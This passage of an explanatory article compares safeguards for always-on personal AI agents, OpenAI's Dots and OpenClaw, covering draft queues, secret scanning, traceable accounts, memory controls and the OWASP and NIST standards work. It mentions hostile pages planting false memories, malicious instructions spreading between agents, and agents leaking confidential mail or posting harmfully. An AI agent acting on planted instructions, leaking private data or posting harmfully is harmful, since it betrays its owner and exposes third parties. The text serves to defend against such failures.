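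| Secret scanning | Passwords, access tokens and identity numbers in known formats | Confidential facts in ordinary words, or disguised secrets |
| Approved destinations | Posts and uploads to an attacker's own site | Leaks through an approved public page |
| A separate account traceable to an owner | Use of the owner's personal accounts, and anonymity after harm | The first harmful post |

Drafts prevent more leaks than delayed release when nobody checks the queue. Suppose the head of the firm checks it in 80% of weeks and spots a leak 90% of the time when she looks. If posts stay in the queue until she publishes them, a leak gets out only when she looks and misses it, which is 8% of the time. If posts go out automatically after a day, a leak also gets out whenever she doesn't look, for a total of 28%. However, drafts also hold up harmless posts in the weeks when she is busy.

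Both results assume that she reads carefully. If she caught leaks only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the figures would rise to about 69% and 89%. A secret scanner can help because it doesn't get tired. It would have found the Social Security number in the email Jarvis forwarded, but not the firm's contract terms, which are ordinary sentences with no telltale format. Catching those requires a label showing that they came from private mail.

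A posting limit protects other people more than it protects the agent's owner. In the earlier illustration of a text spreading between agents, limiting each carrier to one post instead of three would slow the spread but not stop it. The limit would not protect the software firm, because a single post can leak a contract.

An agent's separate accounts need to be traceable to its owner. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, but Shambaugh could not find out who ran them. If the company that hosts a blog has verified the agent's owner, it can contact that person or suspend all their agents together. Verification matters because people could register agents on Moltbook in bulk. Traceability may also deter owners who want to do harm, which approval requests from their own agents cannot do.

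### Dots and OpenClaw

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 as always-on personal agents. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each one runs on its own cloud computer with a browser, and that users can link it to over 4,000 apps. In December, OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan. They suit the kind of work the software firm gives its agent. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* suggests using one to turn an interview into social media posts and carry the user's edits across the drafts.

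| | Dots | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting memory | Users can't view or delete individual dot memories | Owners can open and edit the memory files |
| Outgoing messages | Approval for actions that count as sensitive | No mandatory approval |
| Purchases | Should ask before a payment or booking | The owner can allow payments without approval |
| Public posts | Approval if posting counts as sensitive | No mandatory approval |

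The details about Dots come mainly from OpenAI's help pages, as quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user has to take over and complete the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. The examples Xcelcor quotes don't include public posts, so a user who wants to review every post should set that rule explicitly or have the dot produce only drafts.

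To let the dot sign in to a website, the user approves a saved login. The dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies. With the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it. But the approval doesn't specify which messages or posts the dot may write on the site, so it is a much broader permission than a single-use token for a purchase.

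A separate setting controls which websites the dot may open. With "Always ask", the dot asks before opening each new site, and OpenAI advises against "Always allow". An activity view lists the steps the dot took in each task, which helps a user investigate a mistake but doesn't prevent one.

Memory is the weakest part of these controls. A dot shares memories with ChatGPT, and turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing but doesn't delete what the dot already has. A user who suspects that a hostile page planted a false memory can't inspect that memory or delete it individually. OpenClaw's owner can open a text file and delete the false memory, but the agent may already have acted on it without asking for approval.

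Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* describes OpenClaw as having no mandatory approval step. It contrasts this with ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product that required approval before sending email and blocked bank transfers. The description dates from OpenClaw's early months, and the framework has changed a great deal since then. An owner could also add an approval step even if the framework didn't require one.

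OpenAI makes broader promises in its announcements than in its help pages. *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control", which is hard to reconcile with memories that users can't see. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a more concrete example, in which a dot notices a price drop and starts a refund request "once you approve". *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists rules that users can write and a separate check before a dot acts. These kinds of safeguard are useful, but users also need to know how often they fail. OpenAI says its defences against malicious instructions reduce the risk without eliminating it.

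### Do any standards require approval?

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes software security guidance, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes memory and context poisoning, as well as human-agent trust exploitation, in which people rely too heavily on an agent and approve something harmful. A developer can use the list to look for gaps but faces no penalty for ignoring it.

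The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research into agent security and identity. The initiative is a programme for developing standards, so a product can't comply with it as it could with a finished standard. NIST is not a regulator, and neither it nor OWASP can require a company to hold a post for review. A contract or law could make their guidance binding by referring to it.
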